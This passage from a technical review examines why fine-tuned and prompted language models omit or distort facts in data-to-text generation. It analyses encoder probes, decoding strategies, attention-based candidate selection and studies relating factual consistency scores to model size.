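BART omitted content from the development records, which were not in the training data, at almost the same rate as from the training records. It could therefore handle new combinations of familiar material. The test set also has categories and names that never occur in training, and the omission rate there was about nine times as high. Distortions rose even more, from 2% of the training texts to 40% of the test texts.

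### Encoder, decoder and decoding strategy

BART and T5 each consist of two networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns each token in the record into a vector, a list of numbers that also reflects the surrounding tokens. The decoder uses these vectors and the tokens generated so far to calculate probabilities for the next token, and a decoding strategy then picks one. An omission could arise in the encoder, the decoder or the decoding strategy.

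To test the last stage, Faille and colleagues generated texts for 500 test records with greedy decoding, beam search, top-k sampling and nucleus sampling. They measured how far two strategies omitted the same names and values:

overlap = (entities that both strategies omit) / (entities that at least one of them omits)

If greedy decoding omits Turkey and beam search omits Turkey and Istanbul, the overlap is 1/2, because both strategies omit one of the two entities. Based on the annotators' labels, the average overlap between two strategies ranged from 0.53 to 0.63 for omissions and from 0.69 to 0.81 for distortions. Faille and colleagues concluded that the decoding strategy was probably not the main cause of these errors.

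That conclusion is reasonable, but the decoding strategy still matters. An average overlap of 0.6 means that, on average, 40% of the entities missing from at least one of two texts for the same record were missing from only one of them. The disagreement may be larger, because the study does not specify how it scored records for which neither strategy omitted anything, and counting those as full agreement would raise the average overlap. On the full test set, the detector also flagged fewer texts from greedy decoding (844 of 1,779) than from any of the other three strategies (974 to 985 each).

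*Attention Is Indeed All You Need* found a larger effect on E2E, where T5-base had a slot error rate of 1.85% with greedy decoding and 3.94% with beam search. The researchers blame E2E's unreliable reference texts, and a small example shows how this could happen. Suppose every training text about The Waterman begins "The Waterman is a restaurant by the river". 40% of them end there, and the other 60% continue with "and", followed by one of three equally common ways to state the price. Greedy decoding chooses "and", the more common continuation, and then gives the price. Beam search compares complete texts. The short one has a probability of 0.40 and each of the longer ones has 0.20, so beam search leaves out the price, although most of the training texts include it.

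### Looking for omissions in the encoder

Faille and colleagues then turned to the encoder. They used two probes, which are tests of whether a network's internal values carry information about its later behaviour. One probe measures similarity:

1. Encode the record and average its vectors into one.
2. Replace an omitted entity with the placeholder for an unknown word, encode the record again, and measure the similarity between the old and new averages.
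3. Do the same for each entity that the text mentions, and average those similarities.
4. Check whether the similarity for the omitted entity is higher.

If the encoder represented an entity weakly, removing it should change little. In the record about Nurhan Atasoy, the text omitted Turkey. If replacing Turkey gives a similarity of 0.98 and replacing the mentioned entities gives an average of 0.95, the record supports the hypothesis.

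One possible explanation for omissions is that the encoder represents omitted entities more weakly than mentioned ones. If it represented both equally well, about half of the cases would fit this explanation by chance. For omissions, 68% did. The share was 77% for KELM but 52%, close to chance, for WebNLG's unfamiliar test categories. For distortions it was 44%, so a weak signal does not explain them.

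The similarity probe may be affected by how often an entity appears in the record. In the example, Nurhan Atasoy is the subject of four triples, while Turkey appears in one. Replacing Atasoy's name would probably change the average more, even if the encoder represented both names equally well. Since a text rarely omits its main subject, part of the 68% could reflect an entity's role in the record rather than how well it was encoded.

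The other probe is a small neural network that takes the averaged vectors of a record and of one entity, and predicts whether the text will mention that entity. Faille and colleagues trained it on records for which BART had omitted something. The F1 scores below measure how well it identified the omitted entities. Balanced accuracy averages its accuracy on omitted entities and its accuracy on mentioned ones, so guessing gives 0.5.

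| Test | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted entities | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Classifier trained on random labels | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| BART encoder with random weights | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Only entities that BART mentions in some texts and omits in others | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Entities that are not in the record at all | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The middle three rows are checks that the classifier uses what the encoder has learned. Training on random labels produced nothing useful, which suggests that the classifier does not score well by memorising its training examples. The other two checks suggest that it does not rely on a list of names that BART often drops. The score fell to chance when the encoder had random weights, even though such an encoder still gives different names different vectors. The classifier also did well on names that BART sometimes includes, where such a list would be little help.

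The last row is an upper bound from a separate classifier. It can detect from the vectors almost perfectly whether an entity is in the record, but omissions are harder to recognise.

A classifier trained on distortions reached an F1 of 0.79 on distortions but only 0.27 on omissions. One trained on omissions scored 0.22 on distortions, so the two kinds of error correspond to different patterns in the encoder. T5-small (60 million parameters) gave similar or stronger results, scoring 89% on the similarity probe and an F1 of 0.80. However, those figures rely on the automatic detector's labels, which include false alarms and some distortions.

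Faille and colleagues also tried to predict omissions without looking inside the model. They trained a logistic regression classifier on 12 features of each entity and its record, including the number of triples, the entity's position, role and length, whether it was a date or number, and how often it occurred in the training data. The classifier's F1 for omissions was only 0.37, so no simple rule such as "BART drops rare names" accounts for them. Its F1 for distortions was 0.59, and the most useful features for predicting those were the entity's position, its number of occurrences, its role as subject or object, and the length of the record.

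### What the probes show about cause

The probes show that the encoder's output differs when an omission follows. Faille and colleagues conclude that the encoder plays an important role, but note that probing finds only correlations. The encoder might lose information about Turkey. It might instead keep the information but represent Turkey as something writers seldom mention, and the decoder would then leave it out because it learned to omit such things. Or some other property of the record might affect both the encoder's output and the text.

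The decoding test gives some evidence against complete loss in the encoder. The encoder processes each record before decoding starts, so all four decoding strategies use the same vectors. If one strategy omits an entity and another includes it, the vectors must have contained enough information to state it, unless the decoder guessed. A decoder could guess Turkey from Istanbul, but not a population density of 2691.0. This argument applies only to entities that some strategies omitted and others included. Omissions common to all four could come from the encoder or the decoder, because every strategy relies on the same decoder's probabilities.

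Researchers could also run the upper-bound classifier on omitted entities alone. If it still classifies them as part of the record, the encoder did not lose them. An intervention would be better evidence. For example, researchers could find a record for which BART mentions Turkey with one order of the triples and omits it with another, then copy Turkey's vectors from the first run into the second. If the new text mentions Turkey, the difference in those vectors caused the omission.

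### Longer records

Models omit more when the record is longer. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* tested a fully fine-tuned T5-large and T5-Gemma2, a newer encoder-decoder model fine-tuned with LoRA. A DeepSeek model judged whether each WebNLG triple appeared in the generated text. For both models, the share of texts with a missing triple rose from 3% for records of one or two triples to 27% for records of four or more. Errors grew more slowly with length in the prompted models. The judge is fairly reliable at detecting omissions. In a human-checked sample of 110 T5-large texts, it found 10 of the 11 that had them.

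Longer records have more triples to omit, but that doesn't explain the whole increase. If each triple had a 3% chance of being omitted, a record with seven triples, the most in WebNLG, would have a 1 − 0.97⁷ = 19% chance of losing at least one. The observed rate is higher, at 27%, even though many of those records had fewer than seven triples. The risk per triple therefore seems to rise with length, unless the longer records also differ in some other way, such as topic.

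WebNLG records have at most seven triples, so they cannot show how models handle longer inputs. For *Scaling Up Data-to-Text Generation to Longer Sequences* (2025), Osuji, Mille and colleagues collected 537 records about people and cities with 8 to 69 triples each. They tested several systems on 21 of these records, three from each of seven size ranges. Two language models rated the texts from 1 to 7 for omissions, additions, grammar and fluency.

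GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B, which were prompted but not fine-tuned, lost little quality on the longest records. They were better at avoiding omissions than additions. Quality fell more noticeably for Llama 2 13B, which the researchers had fine-tuned on WebNLG, and for a similar model fine-tuned on Irish texts. Llama 2's English texts averaged about 305 words, compared with 191 for the human-written ones, so it was not simply stopping early. Its texts were also far more repetitive.

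This is only weak evidence that fine-tuning on short records causes omissions on long ones. The fine-tuned models were also older and smaller than most of the prompted ones, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which was not fine-tuned on WebNLG, also declined visibly. Osuji and colleagues did not have people check the ratings, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated its own texts. The judges gave lower scores when the researchers deleted the last 10%, 30% or 50% of the sentences from human-written texts, so they could detect large omissions, but a single value missing from the middle is much harder to detect.

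Scores for the human-written texts also fell as records grew. This may be partly because of faulty data, such as a triple that gives Baghdad as a person's occupation. A sensible writer might leave out such a triple, but under the instructions, this would count as an omission.

### Using attention to choose a complete text

The method in *Attention Is Indeed All You Need* reduces omissions without retraining the model. It relies on cross-attention, which lets the decoder use the encoder's vectors. At every step, the decoder gives each input token a weight between 0 and 1, with higher weights giving the token's vector more influence. The decoder has several layers, each with several sets of weights, and the method takes the highest weight from each layer's sets.

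The researchers noticed that T5 and BART often gave a high weight to an omitted value just as the text was about to end. In one example, a generated question about multiplayer games never mentioned the Xbox, which was in the record. The word "Xbox" received a high weight at the end. The method uses this pattern and two others to decide which values a text mentions:

1. Beam search generates ten candidate texts.
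2. If an input token has a weight above 0.9 in the decoder's first layer, the decoder has probably just copied it. The program records a definite mention of that value.
3. If a token's average weight over the lower half of the layers is above 0.4 for T5-small or 0.3 for BART-base, the decoder is probably about to paraphrase it. The program records a provisional mention.
4. When the end of the text becomes the most probable continuation, the program averages the weights over all layers. Any value with a weight above 0.1 loses its provisional mention.
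5. The program counts the values without a mention and chooses the candidate with the fewest. If there is a tie, it takes the one with the highest probability, adjusted for length.

Suppose a candidate describes The Waterman's name, price and type but not its location. The decoder may have given "riverside" a high weight earlier, when a phrase about the river was possible, and the program would have provisionally recorded the location as mentioned. If "riverside" has a weight of 0.2 at the end, the program cancels the mention and counts an omission. It can then choose another candidate that does state the location.

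The researchers tested the method on ViGGO, E2E and MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues on seven subjects. They measured slot error rates with hand-written rules, and also tried using those rules to choose among the ten candidates:

| Dataset and model | Greedy decoding | Beam search | Beam search with attention | Beam search with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViGGO, T5-small | 1.65% | 0.95% | 0.49% | 0.24% |
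| ViGGO, BART-large | 5.50% | 1.78% | 1.41% | 0.27% |
| E2E, T5-small | 1.60% | 2.85% | 0.04% | 0.02% |
| E2E, T5-base | 1.85% | 3.94% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| MultiWOZ, T5-small | 1.15% | 1.06% | 0.60% | 0.41% |
| MultiWOZ, BART-base | 1.18% | 1.12% | 0.63% | 0.40% |

The results in the last column look better than they should because the same rules were used to choose the texts and to score them. The attention method did not use the rules, so its results are a fairer test. It cut errors by about half or more in most of these settings, with almost no change in BLEU. BART-large improved less on ViGGO, but the researchers drew no conclusions about this model because it had performed poorly overall.

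The E2E results also indicate that the omissions there arose in the decoder's probabilities or the search. An error rate near zero means that at least one of the ten candidates was nearly always complete. All ten came from the same encoder output, so the encoder had preserved the values. But E2E has few attributes and mostly familiar values, and the encoder may lose more when names and categories are new, as in WebNLG's test set.

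The method cannot help if all ten candidates omit the same value. It most commonly makes mistakes on yes-or-no attributes, because the decoder often gives little weight to the "yes" or "no". For example, it accepted a text describing a game as unavailable on Linux when the record listed it as available. It also cannot detect hallucinations unrelated to the record. On a graphics card, choosing by attention took 11 to 18% longer than choosing by rules, but on an ordinary processor the two took about the same time.

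A bigger limitation today is that Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma3 have no separate encoder and therefore no cross-attention, so developers would have to find equivalent patterns in a single network that processes both the record and the text.

Later work has moved towards correcting the finished text, an approach that works with any generator. Efimov-Zhang and colleagues use their error-labelling model to list the omitted, incorrect and extra triples, and a second model uses the list to revise the text, for up to three rounds. On the output of an existing WebNLG system, three rounds with Llama 3.1-8B as the reviser raised BLEU only from 53.8 to 53.9 and PARENT from 65.6 to 65.7. Without the list, when the reviser had to find the errors itself, BLEU fell to 47.3 and PARENT to 62.7, so the list at least prevented harmful changes.

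Efimov-Zhang and colleagues attribute the small gains to the high quality of the original system. They warn that a mistake by the error-labelling model can cause an unnecessary edit. BLEU and PARENT are also poor measures of this remedy, and the researchers did not report how many omissions remained after revision.

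## How automatic consistency scores change with model size

A research group at the Indian Statistical Institute ran three studies of whether larger fine-tuned models make fewer errors when they describe a record, and the results seem to conflict. In July 2024 the group reported that larger models were often less faithful to the record. In November 2024 it reported that they were generally more consistent. In 2025 it reported that consistency improves quickly up to about 3 to 4 billion parameters and then levels off. All three studies relied mainly on automatic scores, but they used different scores and different methods of generating text.

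### BARTScore in five model families

For the July 2024 study, Mahapatra and Garain fine-tuned twelve models on each of five datasets and measured faithfulness with BARTScore, run from the record to the generated text. They converted the usual average log-probability into a typical probability per token:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here pᵢ is the probability that a separate BART model gives to token i of the text after reading the record. On E2E, OPT's score fell from 0.057 at 2.7 billion parameters to 0.053 at 6.7 billion and 0.050 at 13 billion. The typical probability per token was therefore about 12% lower for the largest model than for the smallest. These are the scores for the smallest and largest model in each family:

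| Family | E2E | ViGGO | WikiTableText | DART | WebNLG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, 0.14B → 0.41B | 0.088 → 0.092 | 0.047 → 0.046 | 0.066 → 0.066 | 0.061 → 0.065 | 0.097 → 0.094 |
| T5, 0.22B → 0.74B | 0.091 → 0.093 | 0.052 → 0.048 | 0.072 → 0.072 | 0.067 → 0.068 | 0.093 → 0.095 |
| BLOOM, 1.1B → 7B | 0.089 → 0.086 | 0.042 → 0.040 | 0.057 → 0.056 | 0.064 → 0.063 | 0.090 → 0.088 |
| OPT, 2.7B → 13B | 0.057 → 0.050 | 0.045 → 0.043 | 0.068 → 0.065 | 0.063 → 0.063 | 0.089 → 0.087 |
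| Llama 2, 7B → 13B | 0.094 → 0.089 | 0.050 → 0.048 | 0.062 → 0.061 | 0.073 → 0.074 | 0.106 → 0.105 |

The score fell in 16 of the 25 comparisons, rose in 6 and stayed the same in 3. In BLOOM, OPT and Llama 2 it fell in 13 of 15, which is too regular to attribute to chance alone, although the comparisons share models and datasets and so aren't independent. Ten of the 16 falls were 0.002 or less. Mahapatra and Garain describe all the results as statistically significant, but a significant difference of 0.001 can still be too small to matter to a reader.

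By contrast, other scores for the same texts mostly rose with model size. Between the smallest and largest model in each family, BLEU rose in 20 of the 25 comparisons. PARENT, which compares the text with both the record and the reference text, rose in 16 and fell in 7. PARENT and BARTScore both use the record, but their overall trends with model size are opposite.

Wording could explain this. BART can more easily predict text that repeats the record's words, so an accurate paraphrase tends to get a lower BARTScore. If larger models write more like the human writers and less like the flattened record, BLEU and PARENT could rise while BARTScore falls, without any change in accuracy. Mahapatra and Garain did not test this, and they had no human ratings to show whether the larger models made more factual errors.

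### Llama 2 and T5-large

Mahapatra and Garain also conclude that Llama 2 is less faithful than T5-large, and they recommend smaller model families for uses such as medical reports. Their own BARTScore results do not support the comparison:

| Model | E2E | ViGGO | WikiTableText | DART | WebNLG | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large | 0.093 | 0.048 | 0.072 | 0.068 | 0.095 | 0.0752 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.094 | 0.050 | 0.062 | 0.073 | 0.106 | 0.0770 |
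| Llama 2 13B | 0.089 | 0.048 | 0.061 | 0.074 | 0.105 | 0.0754 |

Llama 2 7B scores higher than T5-large on four of the five datasets. Llama 2 13B scores higher on two, lower on two and the same on one. T5-large has a clear lead over both only on WikiTableText. The comparison also mixes training methods, since T5 was fully fine-tuned and Llama 2 was fine-tuned with QLoRA.

T5-large had a higher consistency score than every OPT and BLOOM model on all five datasets, although OPT-13B has more than 17 times as many parameters. A larger model from another family therefore does not always score higher.

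### Four scores that rose with size

Four months later, *An Extensive Evaluation of Factual Consistency in Large Language Models* tested the same twelve models on the same datasets, but fine-tuned all of them with QLoRA, including T5 and BART. It also used nucleus sampling (p = 0.95) instead of beam search, and replaced BARTScore with SummaC-Conv, AlignScore, QAFactEval and NEOverlap. NEOverlap checks whether the text and its source name the same people, places and organisations.

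With these scores, the largest model in a family usually beat the smallest:

| Score | Largest model higher | Largest model lower |
|---|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 21 of 25 | 4 of 25 |
| NEOverlap | 23 of 25 | 2 of 25 |
| AlignScore | 22 of 25 | 3 of 25 |
| QAFactEval | 24 of 25 | 1 of 25 |

All ten exceptions were in the OPT or Llama 2 families. Both Llama 2 models also beat T5-large on every score for every dataset, contrary to the July conclusion. T5-large still beat all the OPT and BLOOM models on all four scores for E2E, so model family still mattered as well as size.

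To compare families, the study calculates a rate of change from the scores f₁ and f₂ of the smallest and largest model and their sizes m₁ and m₂:

rate = log(f₂ / f₁) / log(m₂ / m₁)

A rate of 0.23 means that doubling the size multiplies the score by 2^0.23, or about 1.17. For AlignScore on WebNLG, the published scores give these rates:

| Family | Size in billions | AlignScore | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
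| BART | 0.14 → 0.41 | 0.387 → 0.655 | 0.49 |
| T5 | 0.22 → 0.75 | 0.546 → 0.721 | 0.23 |
| BLOOM | 1.1 → 7 | 0.610 → 0.780 | 0.13 |
| OPT | 2.7 → 13 | 0.776 → 0.815 | 0.03 |
| Llama 2 | 7 → 13 | 0.877 → 0.875 | 0.00 |

The gain shrinks as the starting size increases. The study suggests that the logarithmic scale may explain why Llama 2 improved so little, but the plain differences in score also shrink, from 0.27 for BART to slightly below zero for Llama 2. A simpler explanation is that size helps less once a model has a few billion parameters.

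The November study usually treated the reference text as the source when computing these scores, whereas BARTScore in July used the record. Flawed reference texts can therefore distort the November scores, as they do BLEU, and some of the improvement with size may come from larger models imitating the reference texts more closely.

The two 2024 studies also disagree about source-reference divergence. Smaller models seemed less affected by it in the July study, and larger models seemed less affected in the November study. The November conclusion rests on larger models scoring higher at every level of divergence, but a model can score higher and still be affected just as much. For example, a larger model whose score drops from 0.8 to 0.6 has lost as much as a smaller one whose score drops from 0.6 to 0.4.

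### Human ratings of 20 texts at a time

The November study also asked three graduate students to compare texts with their records. For each combination of model and dataset, they judged 20 texts and answered yes or no to whether each contained incorrect or irrelevant facts. The table gives the share of texts that did:

| Model | E2E | DART | WikiTableText |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 23% | 32% | 37% |
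| T5-large | 15% | 22% | 32% |
| OPT-2.7B | 19% | 25% | 18% |
| OPT-13B | 16% | 22% | 14% |
| Llama 2 7B | 12% | 15% | 21% |
| Llama 2 13B | 12% | 17% | 17% |

The larger model did better in seven of the nine comparisons, and the students agreed fairly well with one another (0.76, where 1 is perfect). Their judgements support the automatic scores and are more relevant to hallucination because the students checked the records.

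The samples are too small to measure the size of the effect. With 20 texts per dataset, each text counts for five percentage points, and most of the gaps between two models of the same family are smaller than that. Averaged over the three datasets, the share fell from 31% to 23% for T5, from 21% to 17% for OPT and from 16% to 15% for Llama 2. With 60 texts per model, chance could easily produce any of these differences.

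The percentages are also inconsistent with the stated method, a majority vote on each text. With 20 texts, that method can produce only multiples of 5%, but 15 of the 18 figures are not, so either the samples were larger or the calculation was different. *A comprehensive study on factual consistency in LLMs for data-to-text generation* (Mahapatra and Garain, 2025), the journal version, reports the same main findings.

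### Two curves for the effect of size

In 2025, Mahapatra and colleagues tried to describe the effect of size with a formula. They used QLoRA to fine-tune eight Pythia models (70 million to 12 billion parameters), six OPT models (130 million to 13 billion) and five BLOOM models (560 million to 7 billion). Their measure of inconsistency is 1 − z, where z is a consistency score between 0 and 1. For each family, dataset and score, they fitted two curves, with x as the size in billions of parameters:

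power law: f(x) = A × x^a + B

exponential: f(x) = C × e^(bx) + D

Researchers commonly use power laws to describe how a language model's prediction loss falls as its size increases. If a and b are negative, the power-law and exponential curves both fall towards a floor, B or D. The part above the floor is the inconsistency that a larger model can remove. Under a power law, the same share of it disappears with each doubling of model size, while under an exponential curve, the same share disappears with each additional billion parameters. "Exponential scaling" here means that inconsistency falls rapidly and then plateaus, not that errors multiply as models grow.

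Suppose b = −1, C = 0.4 and D = 0.2. The table compares this curve with a power law that has almost the same values at 1 and 4 billion parameters and a floor of zero:

| Parameters | Exponential: 0.4 × e^(−x) + 0.2 | Power law: 0.347 × x^(−0.37) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| 1 billion | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 2 billion | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 4 billion | 0.21 | 0.21 |
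| 7 billion | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 13 billion | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The exponential curve predicts almost no improvement in consistency from 4 to 13 billion parameters, while the power law predicts that inconsistency falls by more than a third. The two curves are nearly identical between 0.5 and 4 billion parameters, so only results from very small and very large models can distinguish them. A power law with a floor above zero would be even harder to distinguish from the exponential curve.

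Leaving out the fits with large margins of error, Mahapatra and colleagues found values of b between −1.8 and −0.6. At 3 billion parameters, 5% of the removable inconsistency is left if b = −1, 17% if b = −0.6, and less than 1% if b = −1.8. Removing 95% of it would take 5 billion parameters at the slowest rate and 1.7 billion at the fastest, so their estimate that inconsistency stabilises at around 3 to 4 billion parameters is a rough average.

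### Three checks on the curves

Mahapatra and colleagues put each pair of curves through three stages of validation:

1. **Prediction.** They divided the data into five parts, fitted the curve to four of them and measured its error on the remaining one, repeating this for each part. Their error measure, the Huber loss, is half the squared error for errors up to 1 and grows in a straight line beyond that.
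2. **Goodness of fit.** An F-test checked whether the curve explained the data better than a constant average would, at a significance level of 0.05.
3. **Comparison.** If both curves passed, Vuong's likelihood-ratio test compared them, at a stricter level of 0.005.

The last test calculates a difference d for each data point, which is the logarithm of the point's likelihood under one curve minus the logarithm of its likelihood under the other. With n points, the test statistic is:

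V = √n × mean(d) / √variance(d)

V is large if one curve fits better by a similar margin at most points. It stays near zero if the curves fit about equally well, or if each fits better at different points.

With nucleus sampling, the power-law and exponential curves both passed the F-test in most cases for Pythia and OPT, and the exponential curve then usually fitted better. The power law fitted better for OPT on ViGGO when scored by AlignScore, and for BLOOM on WikiTableText when scored by UniEval. BLOOM's results often failed the F-test, so the two curves were not compared, and on E2E neither curve fitted its results for any of the four scores.

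### What so few models can show

Each curve has three adjustable numbers and is fitted to a family of only five to eight models. If each model supplies one point, the prediction stage for BLOOM fits three numbers to four models and predicts the fifth. Mahapatra and colleagues treat BLOOM's failures as outliers, probably caused by having only five models. If so, the OPT results are also doubtful, since OPT has only six.

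One OPT result shows how unstable the fits can be. For AlignScore on WikiTableText, the exponential curve had an average prediction loss of 2,820, although inconsistency can only be between 0 and 1. At least one held-out prediction must have been wrong by thousands. The power law also did badly, with a loss of 64. The exponential curve still passed the F-test and won the comparison despite its poor predictions.

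The later stages also have problems. The F-test requires a straight line, so the researchers took logarithms. This straightens the curves only if the floor is subtracted first, and they had to estimate the floor from the same few points. Vuong's test relies on a normal approximation meant for large samples, and a strict significance level does not help much if that approximation is poor.

The 60 fits for each decoding strategy (three families, five datasets and four scores) are also weaker evidence than 60 independent fits would be, because they use only 19 pre-trained models. If one Pythia model happened to be unusually good, it would affect all 20 Pythia fits.

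The broad pattern is more believable than the exact formula. Inconsistency fell quickly among small models and slowly among large ones, and the November scores follow the same pattern in families with different starting sizes. Whether there is a plateau matters more to a developer than whether the curve is exponential or a power law with a floor. Mahapatra and colleagues warn that the fitted numbers may not carry over to other models or datasets. Pythia, OPT and BLOOM date from 2022 and 2023, so a plateau at 3 to 4 billion parameters in these families doesn't indicate where Qwen3 or Gemma3 would level off.

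### A reversal under greedy decoding and beam search

Mahapatra and colleagues used nucleus sampling for their main results in 2025 and repeated the experiment with greedy decoding, beam search with three candidates and top-k sampling with k = 640. Inconsistency fell as models grew under both nucleus and top-k sampling, but in some cases on E2E and ViGGO it rose with size under greedy decoding and beam search.

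This reversal was concentrated in the OPT family. The researchers point it out for OPT on E2E by all four scores, with both greedy decoding and beam search. They also mention BLOOM on E2E in some of these eight combinations of score and decoding method and ViGGO in one, but never mention Pythia.

They suggest two causes. Greedy decoding and beam search favour the most probable words, so they may reinforce errors in the training texts. Larger models may also overfit E2E and ViGGO, which each cover a single narrow domain.

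The coffee-shop example from the section on training texts shows how the first cause could work. Half of the records describe coffee shops, and writers add an unsupported "family-friendly" to 60% of the texts about them and to no others. Suppose a small model has learned only the overall rate of 30%, while a large one has learned that the phrase goes with coffee shops. If there is only one accurate alternative, the share of all texts with the invented attribute is:

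| Model | Greedy decoding | Nucleus sampling, total of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 30% |
| Large | 50% | 30% |

The large model has learned the training data better but does worse under greedy decoding. The difference doesn't show under sampling, because both models add the phrase to 30% of texts overall.

Sampling can also make small models look worse than greedy decoding would. Suppose The Waterman's price range is high. A small model gives "high" a probability of 0.70, "moderate" 0.15, "cheap" 0.10 and everything else 0.05. A large model gives "high" 0.95. Greedy decoding picks the right word in both cases. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.95 keeps three words for the small model and picks a wrong one 0.25/0.95 = 26% of the time, while for the large model it keeps only "high". Scores that improve with model size under sampling may therefore improve much less, or not at all,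 under greedy decoding.

No direct evidence supports either of the researchers' explanations. Errors in the training texts are a doubtful cause, because ViGGO's creators allowed no omissions and the researchers probably used the corrected version of E2E. They also reported no reversal on WikiTableText, even though some of its reference texts add facts. Overfitting better explains which datasets showed the reversal, and comparing the models' errors on training and test records would help test that explanation.

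The problem may also appear in error counts, not only in these scores. In *Attention Is Indeed All You Need*, T5-base had a higher slot error rate on E2E than the smaller T5-small, with both greedy decoding and beam search. But those rates include omissions, which barely affect consistency scores, so the two results may have different causes.

### How far decoding and the choice of score explain the conflict

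The July 2024 study used beam search and found its largest fall in BARTScore for OPT on E2E. The November study found the reversal most consistently for the same model family and dataset. The two results support each other because they come from different scores and separate training runs. The decoding strategy probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies for this family and dataset.

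Eight of the 16 falls in July were on E2E or ViGGO. Decoding is a weaker explanation for the other eight, which were on WikiTableText, DART or WebNLG, where the later study reported no reversal under beam search. None of these eight falls exceeded 0.003, and BARTScore's sensitivity to wording could explain changes this small. PARENT rose on many of the same texts, which makes this explanation more plausible.

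The range of sizes matters too. The OPT models in July started at 2.7 billion parameters and the Llama 2 models at 7 billion. On an exponential curve with b = −1, only 7% of the removable inconsistency remains at 2.7 billion, so growing to 13 billion could improve accuracy only slightly. A slight change in wording could easily outweigh that improvement. T5 and BART, with fewer than a billion parameters, had more room to improve, and their BARTScore rose in five of ten comparisons and fell in three.

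The studies cannot separate these explanations because they differ in several ways. A direct test would use one set of trained models, generate texts with both beam search and sampling, and score each text against its record with both BARTScore and AlignScore. If BARTScore fell with model size under both decoding strategies while AlignScore rose, the choice of score would explain the difference. If both scores fell with size under beam search and rose under sampling, the decoding strategy would explain it.

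### The journal version

*Exponential Scaling of Factual Inconsistency in Data-to-Text Generation with Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Mahapatra, Roy and Garain, 2025) extends the work to six model families. It adds human evaluation and two more training methods, full fine-tuning and prefix-tuning. Prefix-tuning leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a short set of extra vectors placed before the input. The paper again concludes that an exponential curve describes inconsistency better than a power law. Because the pattern held across three training methods, QLoRA alone is unlikely to have produced it.

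The journal version also finds exponential curves for computing power and for the amount of fine-tuning data. The result for computing power may add little, because the computation needed for fine-tuning grows roughly in proportion to model size when the dataset and number of training passes are fixed. A curve that is exponential in model size is therefore also exponential in computation. The result for data is more useful to a developer because it means that additional training pairs, like additional parameters, help a lot at first and then very little.

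The researchers also present a mathematical rationale for why inconsistency should fall exponentially under typical data-to-text conditions. In terms of model size, the exponential curve is equivalent to this equation:

df/dx = b × (f − D)

Under the exponential curve, each additional billion parameters removes the same fraction of the inconsistency that remains above the floor. With b = −1, that fraction is 63%, whether the model grows from 1 to 2 billion parameters or from 12 to 13 billion. This is a strong assumption, because the first step doubles the model and the second enlarges it by only 8%. A theoretical case for the exponential curve has to explain why improvement depends on the number of parameters added instead of the proportion by which the model grows.

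### Omissions and the floor of the curve

The consistency scores in these studies do not separate omissions from hallucinations, so a fall in inconsistency from 0.4 to 0.2 could mean that the larger model hallucinates less or that its output contains fewer claims. The students in the November study looked for incorrect and irrelevant facts, so their ratings do not measure omissions.

The scores are not error rates. OPT-13B had an AlignScore of 0.48 on WikiTableText, but the students found incorrect or irrelevant facts in 14% of its texts. Part of the gap arises because AlignScore compared the texts with references, while the students compared them with the records. Errors by AlignScore may also contribute, since it wrongly flagged many supported sentences when Huang and Lane tested it on data-to-text outputs.

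False alarms of this kind would also affect where the curve levels off. If a score gives perfectly accurate texts an average of 0.8, even a perfectly accurate model would have an average measured inconsistency of 0.2, whatever its size. The plateau could then be a limit of the score, and models beyond 4 billion parameters might still be improving. Researchers could find that limit by scoring texts that people have checked against the records and found to be accurate.

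## Counted omissions and hallucinations in models of different sizes

Studies that count omissions and hallucinations separately avoid the ambiguity of consistency scores, but they use different units.

If a text about The Waterman leaves out that the restaurant is by the riverside and family-friendly, it can be counted as one faulty text or as two missing values out of six. Huidrom, Belz and Lorandi (2024), in *Differences in Semantic Errors Made by Different Types of Data-to-text Systems*, would count six omissions, because their annotators marked the subject, predicate and object of every triple that a text left out. With the record written as five triples, their rate would be 6/5, or 1.2 omissions per triple. Other studies use ratings. Sedoc, Mille and colleagues (2025), in *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation*, had people rate on a seven-point scale whether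 a text contained all the information in the record, and whether it contained only that information.

Only rows with the same study and unit can be ranked against each other in this table:

| Study | Model | Parameters | Fine-tuned or prompted | Dataset | Unit | Omissions | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huidrom and colleagues | Ten systems, mostly T5 and BART | Various | Fine-tuned | WebNLG | Marked spans per triple | 0.224 | 0.206 |
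| Huidrom and colleagues | GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 | Undisclosed; 70B | Prompted | WebNLG | Marked spans per triple | 0.195 | 0.305 |
| *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* | BART-base | 0.14B | Fine-tuned | WebNLG | Share of texts, by human check | 25% | 40% major, 22% minor |
| *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* | Llama 3.3 | 70B | Prompted | WebNLG | Share of texts, by human check | 6% | 5% major, 7% minor |
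| Sedoc and colleagues | Llama 2 | 7B | Fine-tuned | GEM 2024 | Rating from 1 to 7 (7 is best) | 4.73 | 4.56 |
| Sedoc and colleagues | Mistral | 7B | Fine-tuned | GEM 2024 | Rating from 1 to 7 (7 is best) | 5.43 | 5.31 |
| Kasner and Dušek | Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr | 7B | Prompted | QUINTD-1 | Share of texts with any marked error, by human check | Not counted | 76–86% |
| Song and colleagues | Qwen3 | 1.7B | Fine-tuned | QUINTD-1 | Marked errors per text, by GPT-5.1 | Not counted | 4.66 |
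| Song and colleagues | Qwen3 | 32B | Fine-tuned | QUINTD-1 | Marked errors per text, by GPT-5.1 | Not counted | 0.61 |
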